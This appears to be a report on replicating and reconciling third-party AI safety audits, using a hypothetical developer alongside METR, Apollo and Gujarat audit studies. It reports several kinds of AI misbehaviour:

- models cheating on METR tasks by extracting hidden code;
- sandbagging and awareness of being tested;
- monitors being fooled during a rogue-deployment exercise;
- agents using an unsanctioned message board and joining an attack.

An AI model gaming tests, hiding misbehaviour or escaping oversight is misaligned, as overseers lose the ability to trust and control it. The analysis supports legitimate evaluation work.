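| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did much better under the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than under the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run under the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

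OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted its model to score well, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

Such scores are easy to misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

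ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate, because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its own developer designed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim:

- To find out what a model can do, use the strongest realistic setup.
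- To compare models, fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either the same harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could afford.

Fernley's claim about breaking into networks concerns what the model can do, so the second auditor needs the strongest realistic setup. A budget of $50 per attempt was probably too small. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound.

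OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost of each success. Ashdown's 20 failures were compatible with a true success rate of 10%. At that rate, and at $50 per attempt, an attacker would pay about $500 on average for each success, which is too little to be much of a barrier.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This reduces the risk that an evaluator will underestimate a model by using a poor harness. But audits that relied mainly on Codex would all share its weaknesses, so a second auditor should also run some tests through a harness the developer did not supply.

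### Three results from one set of runs

Scoring rules can make as much difference as the harness. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

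| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same attempts by the same model, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide range in the middle row.

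The effect was smaller but still large for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate was about 13 hours, and removing successes that came from cheating reduced the estimate to about 6.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the claim is that a model can do long software projects as instructed. It could be a serious mistake if the claim is that Fernley 4 cannot break into networks, because a model that breaks out of its test environment to find an answer has shown some of that skill. The second auditor should therefore check the logs of Ashdown's 20 attempts for cheating, even though Ashdown recorded every attempt as a failure.

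If the rule for scoring cheating could change the conclusion, the auditor should choose its main rule before seeing the results and publish the score under each rule.

### What a replication must hold fixed

To replicate a result, the second auditor has to keep the following the same:

- the model's exact checkpoint, its safeguards and the company that runs it, since some companies run compressed versions that perform worse;
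- the questions, their wording, the tools and the harness;
- the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the time and money allowed for each;
- the scoring instructions, the person or AI model that applies them, and the treatment of refusals and cheating;
- the way of combining several attempts into one score.

The last item can change a score greatly. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task, an auditor who averages the attempts will report 10%. An auditor who allows 20 attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works has an 88% chance of reporting success.

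*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats getting answers from a model and scoring them as separate steps. Auditors who want to compare results should always score the answers the same way. They can vary how they get the answers to find the best a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents that use tools, though it says many of its practices apply to them too.

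The network also warns that a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, so evaluators should run several trials. They should record the model version, settings and exact version of the test software, and keep full logs, including those of any AI grader. If Ashdown kept only its scores, nobody can replicate its tests exactly, and the second auditor should call its own version an approximation.

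UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons. An exact replication may therefore need confidential access to that material.

Another danger is adjusting the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because the prompts may then work only on those questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the test and keeping the rest unseen for the final score. Developers can also make the score misleading by training on the questions. Fernley has seen Ashdown's biology questions, because it redacted them from the report. If any of them got into later training, the model might answer them better,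 or refuse them more often, than new questions on the same subject. The second auditor can check for this by mixing in questions that Fernley has never seen.

The auditor should change one thing at a time where possible. For the network claim, it could first run a few attempts with Ashdown's harness and $50 limit, then raise only the limit, and finally try a better harness. If the model succeeds only after the limit rises, the auditor will have good evidence that Ashdown's budget was too small. If the auditor changed the budget and harness together, it could still show that the model is dangerous, but it would have more trouble explaining why Ashdown's results were different.

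The auditor doesn't need to explain every difference. According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would change a decision, and to run light tests before more thorough ones. If the model breaks into the network on the first expensive attempt, Fernley should restrict it straight away, and the auditor can investigate the cause afterwards.

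### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Both audits can then get the same misleading result. If the model detects both tests and behaves well in each, *r* is close to 1, and changing the questions won't help.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo created situations in which the model understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none of the samples from the comparison versions did. The model may have answered honestly because it thought it was being tested for honesty.

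Reading the model's reasoning helps detect whether it recognised the test, but a transcript that doesn't mention a test doesn't prove that the model was unaware of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure such unstated awareness.

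METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide it. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether it had, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

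This affects how the second auditor should examine Fernley's claim that its model does not sandbag, or deliberately do badly in tests. Ashdown read 200 transcripts with only summaries of the model's reasoning, and reading another 200 that way would add little. The planned test improves on this by using the full reasoning, but the model could still recognise it as a test. Records of the model's ordinary work inside Fernley are a better check because most of that work was not a test. If the model does much better on real scientific tasks than on similar test questions, sandbagging is one possible explanation.

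### METR's tests across four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), on its pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a good example of how an auditor can combine methods. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

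METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes three lines of evidence:

| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information on how the companies used the agents |
| Would they attempt something harmful? | Real incidents, cheating in METR's tests, and the behaviour that the companies' training rewarded |
| Would the company stop them? | Tests of monitoring systems, information on the models' design and experiments on misleading reasoning |

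METR gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave, or to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. This was sensible, because a model that recognises such a test may change its behaviour. This problem is less likely to affect incidents during real work.

One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Because a person plays the attacker, this method avoids the problem of a model recognising the test. It would be a good way to test Fernley's claim that its monitors catch agents that exceed their permissions, although a person may not attack the way a model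 would.

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, so a developer should not cite the second conclusion for its latest models without new evidence.

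METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far, though it does so in an update for its funders. The report covers four companies, so a flaw in METR's methods could affect its conclusions about all of them. A second auditor of any of these companies would probably learn more by designing its own challenges than by repeating METR's.

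## Handling findings that conflict

Ashdown let Fernley 4 spend up to $50 on each attempt to break into a well-defended network. The model failed all 20 attempts, and Ashdown concluded that the evidence supported Fernley's claim. Suppose the second auditor raises the limit to $500 and the model succeeds in four of 30 attempts. Fernley would then have a second audit that contradicts the first and counts against its claim.

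### Six steps, in order

1. Check that both audits address the same claim, model and period. They seem to here, since both teams tested the released checkpoint with its safeguards off. Many conflicts end at this step, because one team tested an April checkpoint and the other tested the model on sale.

2. Compare access and methods. The spending limits differ tenfold, which could explain the different results by itself.

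3. Exchange evidence. With Fernley's permission, each auditor sends the other its full logs, including failed attempts. They should do this before either comments in public, because people find it hard to abandon a position they have published.

4. Let the developer correct facts. Fernley points out that the second auditor's practice network lacked recent security updates, so it was hardly "well-defended". Fernley should have a fixed time to reply, perhaps ten working days, and should do so in writing. It can correct a version number or a description of the network, but it can't edit the conclusion.

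5. Run a deciding test if one exists. This is a test whose possible results both auditors agree how to interpret before they run it. They could give the model 30 attempts at $500 each on a fully updated network, and agree that one genuine break-in refutes the claim. If the true success rate is 10%, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one.

6. Publish what remains disputed. Each auditor states its position in its own words and names the evidence that would change its mind. Until then, Fernley gets no credit for the claim, because it has the burden of persuasion.

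Fernley shouldn't wait for the sixth step before it restricts the model. Restrictions are easy to lift if the break-ins turn out to depend on the missing updates.

The auditors should also ask whether their results differ by more than luck would explain. There were four successes in 50 attempts. If the two setups were equally easy for the model, the chance that all four successes would fall among the second auditor's 30 attempts is

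(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 12%.

So the higher spending limit may have made no difference. Even so, a single genuine success on a well-defended network would refute Fernley's claim that the model *cannot* break in.

METR handles the fourth step well. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one from February 11 and a revision from March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same in May for the report on automated research. Readers can therefore see which criticisms the developer answered by changing its report.

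### Why neither the later nor the more independent audit wins automatically

A later auditor can use newer methods and knows where others have found problems. But it may have less access or test a different model, and the developer may have since trained the model on the test questions. If the question is whether Fernley's staff were safe using the April checkpoint, Ashdown's tests of that checkpoint are better evidence than any test of its successor.

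Independence removes a reason for an auditor to hide a flaw, but it doesn't make the auditor better at finding one. As an invented example, suppose a model has a serious flaw. A commissioned auditor with full access has a 90% chance of finding it and, under pressure from its client, a 70% chance of reporting it if found. An independent auditor with only public access has a 40% chance of finding the flaw and always reports what it finds. The commissioned auditor would then report the flaw 63% of the time and the independent auditor 40% of the time, so a clean report from the commissioned auditor would be more reassuring.

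A commissioned auditor that reports a danger does so against its client's wishes, so a reassuring result from a more independent auditor is a poor reason to dismiss the warning. Independence should count most when the developer wants a particular answer and the answer depends on judgement, such as whether a score of 34% is comfortably below a danger threshold of 50%.

### METR and Anthropic on the pace of progress

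In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. These findings mostly describe different quantities, so they conflict less than they appear to.

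METR compared Anthropic's research pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, regardless of what caused the change. Anthropic's card addressed only the acceleration caused by AI. If Anthropic doubled its pace purely by hiring more researchers, METR's figure would double and Anthropic's would stay the same. Anthropic had used a measure similar to the card's in its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

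METR also estimated what share of the acceleration came from AI. Infobae gives the figure as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, and this makes a rough conversion possible. Call the old pace 1. If the pace is now 2, it has risen by 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic's research 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR said it would not be surprised by a true acceleration nearer 1.3 or 3, so the same calculation is worth doing for those values:

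| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's 80% of the increase | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding, but the top of METR's range is not. The conversion assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. If AI had already raised the old pace by 25%, the middle row would be 2, and the two documents would conflict.

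The documents also differ in the models they cover. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), while Anthropic's September system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those models finished training between July and October, so the card probably could not have covered the last of them.

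METR's 1.9 and the Haiku card's 1.7 also share a source, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than the original. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could make overall progress look faster than it is. If so, both figures are wrong in the same direction, and their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

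Readers could also confuse these quantities with individual productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if that figure were accurate, it would not imply 12 times the progress. In a note on coding at Anthropic, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is multiplied by *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code written increases and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If researchers write eight times as much code and used to spend half their time coding, their output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. The increase would be smaller if the extra code were wordier or less useful than the old code. Research also needs computing power, so the company's overall progress can rise by less than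 its researchers' output.

One disagreement remains, over how Anthropic described its progress in August. METR read both the public risk report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives the details. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

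METR is right about this. Anthropic's sentence was accurate on its central estimate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97. That difference matters when a company must judge whether it has reached a threshold of two.

#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages but left the main conclusions alone. METR's only remedy was to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. The redactions removed its analysis of bottlenecks, which are limits on computing power, data or new ideas that might slow progress down. They also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration and a full description of the data it had seen. METR replaced these with a summary of the data and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to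 describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Outsiders therefore can't complete the third step of the procedure, the exchange of evidence. They can compare METR's 1.9 with Anthropic's 1.7, but they can't check METR's finding that no significant bottleneck seems likely to stop progress within 12 months. METR wasn't confident in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Outsiders can't tell how strongly the redacted evidence supports the dissenters.

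#### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic neither contested nor adopted METR's figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought they were the right decision, though he said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

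McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its status under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, had already written that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

To settle that question, Anthropic and METR would first have to agree on which quantity the threshold refers to, then calculate it from the same models up to the same date. Anthropic could improve the estimate of AI's share by choosing some research projects at random, having their teams work without AI for a month, and comparing them with similar projects that kept using it. That would only measure the effect on individual projects, though, and a company's overall pace also depends on how many large training runs it can afford.

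### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its technical report on the July 2026 attack in the same week as the outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, so a rule favoring the later report would not have helped to resolve any conflict between them.

| | OpenAI's report | Outside investigation |
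|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI | Two METR staff, and Redwood's chief scientist on contract to METR |
| Time on site | OpenAI was examining its own systems | Six days in total |
| Access | OpenAI's own records | Material that OpenAI let the team examine on its premises |
| Payment | OpenAI bore the cost of its own report | None from OpenAI |
| Main subject | How the attack happened and how OpenAI found and contained it | What the agents did, why, and how they worked together |

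The payment terms come from a statement in the outside report, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The two reports overlap less than their dates suggest. OpenAI says it found on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The outside team set out to understand the models' behaviour, so its report does little to corroborate OpenAI's account of its own response. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

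Parts of the outside work depended on OpenAI's choices. The team concentrated on July 7 to 13, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. If both reports treat that week as the incident, their agreement doesn't rule out relevant events before it. The full report does list dates from June 26, so the team looked at least a little beyond that period.

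A more serious limit is that the team used AI agents for much of the analysis and rated their judgement well below a human researcher's. Such agents can count messages fairly safely, but the finding about motive depends on deciding what hundreds of other agents were trying to achieve, which is less safe to leave to them. If OpenAI's staff reached a different view of the motive after months with the complete records, the outside team's independence alone would not be enough reason to prefer its version. The outside report is stronger on redactions than METR's report on Anthropic, because its authors state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

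Press coverage can also make reports seem to conflict or agree when they don't. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents on the message board, while Greenblatt gives about 1,200. Axios also describes two organisations releasing their own analysis, but METR and Redwood published the same report by the same three people, so a second auditor should count it once.

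METR's proposals for a more thorough investigation include tests that would settle disputes about cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough version would include training models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Six days is far too short for that, so readers should treat the August findings on what happened as firmer than those on why.

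### Stating reliance on another auditor

Even when two auditors agree, the second auditor's report must show which conclusions rely on someone else's work. US accountants have a standard for this, the PCAOB's AS 1206, which covers dividing responsibility for an audit with another accounting firm.

Suppose one firm, the lead auditor, audits a large company, and another firm audits the company's Brazilian subsidiary and issues its own report. The lead auditor can take responsibility for the other firm's work, which it must then supervise under a separate standard, or it can divide responsibility under AS 1206. If it divides responsibility, it must make the division clear in its report and disclose how much of the company the other firm audited, for example 18% of revenue. Investors can then see that the lead auditor's opinion on that 18% is based on the other firm's report.

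The lead auditor can divide responsibility with another firm only if that firm states in writing that it is independent and has followed the PCAOB's standards in its work. Otherwise, the lead auditor must do enough work of its own to support an opinion, qualify its opinion, or decline to give one.

An AI auditor can make the same choice for each safety claim. For Fernley's claim that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights, a security firm runs the tests and the second auditor only analyses the results, so dividing responsibility makes sense. For the claim about falsely reporting finished tasks, the second auditor relies on Ashdown after checking a sample. Its report could put this next to the conclusion:

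> This conclusion is based on 300 tasks that Ashdown ran on the released model in May. We rescored ten, chosen at random, and found no errors. A check this small could easily miss an error rate of 10% or more. We did not run any tasks ourselves, and Ashdown remains responsible for the other 290 scores.

AI auditors have no measure like revenue to show how much they relied on someone else's work, but they can report the number of claims and person-days involved. Here, the security firm worked on one of the 12 claims and did ten of the 70 person-days. The report should also identify the most serious claims that depend on other people's work, because one claim about biological weapons can matter more than the other 11 combined.

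The comparison with AS 1206 is weaker in two respects. First, accountants who divide responsibility follow the same standards, so an investor has some idea of what the other firm did. AI auditors have no such shared standards, so the second auditor should attach the coverage record for any finding it relies on. Second, AS 1206 covers firms that audit different parts of a company, so it offers no way to choose between two auditors who examined the same part and disagree. The second auditor can't avoid saying which result it believes by dividing responsibility.

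### Withdrawing, limiting or keeping an earlier finding

Only the auditor that made a finding can withdraw it. A second auditor can stop relying on the finding, publish its reasons and ask the first auditor to act. The first auditor's response should depend on whether the finding was wrong when published or only broader than the evidence allowed.

| Action | When it is right | Example from Ashdown's audit |
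|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The finding was false when published, or the records can't support it | The logs show that the model broke into the network once and the scorer missed it |
| Limit | The finding holds under narrower conditions than the auditor stated | The model fails with $50 per attempt but succeeds with $500 |
| Leave standing | The new evidence is about a different model, period or claim | The released model scores 55% on biology, while the April checkpoint's 34% is still correct |

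A finding that isn't withdrawn can still mislead readers if they apply it to a different version of the model. The 34% score would still be accurate for the April checkpoint, but Fernley would have to stop quoting it in support of the model on sale. Ashdown could help by adding the checkpoint's date to the first line of the finding.

By this test, METR's November report doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw its September card. The card covered an earlier set of models and a different quantity, so its finding can stand if Anthropic states the date and definition with it. The public sentence in the August report needs qualifying. Anthropic could add that its central estimate was just below two and that the true figure might have been higher.

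An auditor shouldn't withdraw a finding just because someone has challenged it. Ashdown could mark the network finding "under review" as soon as the second auditor names a specific fault, then decide once both teams have read the logs. It needs to be equally careful with findings its client dislikes. If Ashdown withdrew an unfavourable finding after a private complaint from Fernley and published no reason, readers could fairly suspect it had given in to pressure.

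The original should stay available, with the date of the change and the reason for it. METR already handles its published reviews this way, and has committed to publishing a further review if Anthropic makes changes that materially affect METR's opinion. Ashdown should also contact anyone it knows has relied on the finding, such as an insurer or a customer, because few people reread an audit report after making their decision.

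## Judging whether a second audit makes the result more credible

Suppose an insurer doubts Fernley's word and has two audit reports on the claim that the public product refuses to help make biological weapons. Ashdown's report supported the claim. The second auditor rescored Ashdown's transcripts, tested the product in other languages, and agreed. The insurer has to decide how much the second report should increase its confidence in the claim.

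A finding's credibility is how much it should change the beliefs of a reader who doesn't trust the developer. Its actual influence can differ, since readers may accept a finding because the auditor is famous, without asking what the auditor did.

### What a favourable report is worth

In this example, a model is safe if the claim about it is true, and the insurer initially thinks Fernley 4 has a 50% chance of being safe. We can represent this as 200 similar models, 100 of them safe and 100 unsafe.

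A strict auditor might pass 90 of the safe models and 10 of the unsafe ones. Since 90 of the 100 models it passes are safe, its favourable report should raise the insurer's belief that a model is safe to 90%. A lenient auditor might pass 99 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones. Since only 99 of the 159 models it passes are safe, its favourable report should raise that belief only to 62%.

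An unfavourable report is more convincing from the lenient auditor than from the strict one. The lenient auditor fails one safe model and 40 unsafe ones, so its unfavourable report should cut the insurer's belief that the model is safe to about 2%. An unfavourable report from the strict auditor should cut it only to 10%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that the model is safe divided by the chance that it isn't:

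odds after a favourable report = odds before × (chance of passing a safe model / chance of passing an unsafe one).

The fraction in brackets is 9 for the strict auditor and 1.65 for the lenient one. If two auditors make their mistakes independently, the insurer can multiply by both fractions. Suppose Ashdown was lenient and the second auditor's report is also favourable:

| Second auditor | What the insurer should believe after both reports |
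|---|---|
| Lenient, and makes the same mistakes as Ashdown | 62% |
| Lenient, but makes its mistakes independently | 73% |
| Strict, and makes its mistakes independently | 94% |

The strict auditor's report alone would have brought the insurer to 90%, so Ashdown's report adds only four percentage points. The reader's initial estimate also matters. A reader who gave Fernley 4 only a 10% chance of being safe should reach 50% after the strict auditor's report alone, or about 15% after the lenient auditor's report alone.

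A long record of favourable reports doesn't show that an auditor is lenient, because the auditor may have examined only safe models. To find out, somebody has to compare the reports with the truth, as a group of economists did for factory auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The system had safeguards that an AI law might also include. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and factories both said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $210. A thorough audit of a textile factory cost about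 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, nine in ten of them in textiles. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the rest in the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked like this:

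- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent experts went back to re-measure the pollution after a random 20% of audit visits, usually within about a week.
- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate 35,000.

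The re-checks exposed widespread false reporting under the old system, most clearly in the readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of it.

| Share of readings just below the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the share of readings in this convenient range was 54 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks. (The study's text gives the gap as 60%, but its chart implies 54.) The new system cut the gap to 25 points, so it greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it.

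Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, organic pollution in their wastewater averaged around 150 milligrams per litre, compared with around 300 at the other plants. Particulate matter fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, which was still above the limit of 150.

The experiment can't show which change produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, re-checks made lying riskier, and the fee was nearly double the 24,000 rupees that plants in the old system reported paying on average. The accuracy bonus started a year later than the other changes, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, since auditors and plants had also had a year to adjust to the scheme. The auditors in the new system had also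 volunteered for it. Copying only the central fund may not produce the same results.

A separate part of the experiment more than doubled how often the regulator's inspectors visited some plants. The inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but the plants' pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because an inspection was still several steps away from any costly penalty. Their analysis was preliminary, and the estimated fall was about half that from the new audits, so the extra visits may have helped a little. Still, the result suggests that more checks may not achieve much when they have few consequences.

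In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its environmental audits, according to 3ie, the nonprofit that supported the study.

How much of this applies to AI depends on why an AI auditor might be wrong. Gujarat's auditors generally knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to report it. Better incentives would help in the same way if AI auditors were softening their findings to please developers. They would help much less if the auditors were honest but had poor tests, because a re-check needs something reliable to compare the first result with. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a week later, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

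Duflo and colleagues also thought their reform would matter less for the largest plants, which had to use engineering colleges and similar institutions as auditors. These were mostly nonprofits with reputations to protect, and probably had less reason to distort results, though the researchers had no data on their accuracy. In this respect METR is more like the colleges than the small firms in the experiment. The Gujarat results therefore apply most directly to the commercial auditors who may enter the market once Illinois requires yearly audits.

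### A second look at New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance.

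In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set of audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also found that the department had neither used its own formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office.

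The department doesn't depend on employers for business, but that independence was not enough to make its review reliable. Anyone reassured by the city's result would have been relying on a reviewer that missed things for ordinary reasons, such as skipping its own procedure.

The Comptroller's 17 findings were potential violations that nobody had yet proved, and several could belong to one company. The Comptroller was also looking for faults in the department's work, so its staff may have flagged doubtful cases. A second reviewer that finds more problems than the first isn't necessarily more accurate, though a gap as wide as one against 17 is hard to explain by eagerness to find fault alone.

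This example applies well to document review. A second auditor could check a developer's published reports against a checklist, much as the Comptroller's staff did, and would not need access to the model. But the staff were checking whether the published audits met the law, so their count provides no evidence about how often a second round of technical tests would find something the first had missed.

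### Joint audits of company accounts

Accountants have the most experience with assigning two auditors to the same client. In a joint audit, two firms share the audit of one company and sign a single opinion. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they often look at abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger than expected for the company's business. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits.

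The results are mixed, and some of the clearest are null:

| Country | Rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Joint audits were compulsory until the mid-2000s, then voluntary | Higher fees, with no significant link to abnormal accruals |
| France | Joint audits have been compulsory since 1966 | Large firms have abnormal accruals similar to those of other European firms |
| Sweden | Voluntary | Companies with joint audits have better audit quality |

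The Danish finding comes from *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit*, which covers listed non-financial companies from 2002 to 2010. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* compares large French companies with their European peers. It even reports that the French companies may do worse on another possible sign of manipulation, the likelihood of only just beating an earnings target. Lobo et al. (2013) include the Swedish result in a summary of earlier research, and also report that only 24% of listed Danish companies kept joint audits once the law let them choose.

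The Swedish companies chose to pay for two auditors, so they may already have been more careful with their accounts. The French and Danish results are harder to dismiss, and they weaken the case that adding a second auditor improves an audit by itself. Each auditor may leave the hard questions to the other or defer to the other's judgment.

However, joint auditors mostly divide the work, so they test few things twice. The research is therefore fairly good evidence against hiring two AI auditors to split one list of claims and sign one report, but weaker evidence against having one auditor retest what another has tested. Abnormal accruals are also an indirect measure, and they could miss benefits of a joint audit.

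One such benefit might be a larger supply of auditors. In the Danish sample, the four largest accounting firms increased their share of the market after joint audits became voluntary. The change in the rule may not have caused this, but requiring two AI auditors could give newer evaluators work they would otherwise lose to METR or Apollo. That would be a reason to require a second auditor even if two auditors did no better than one at first.

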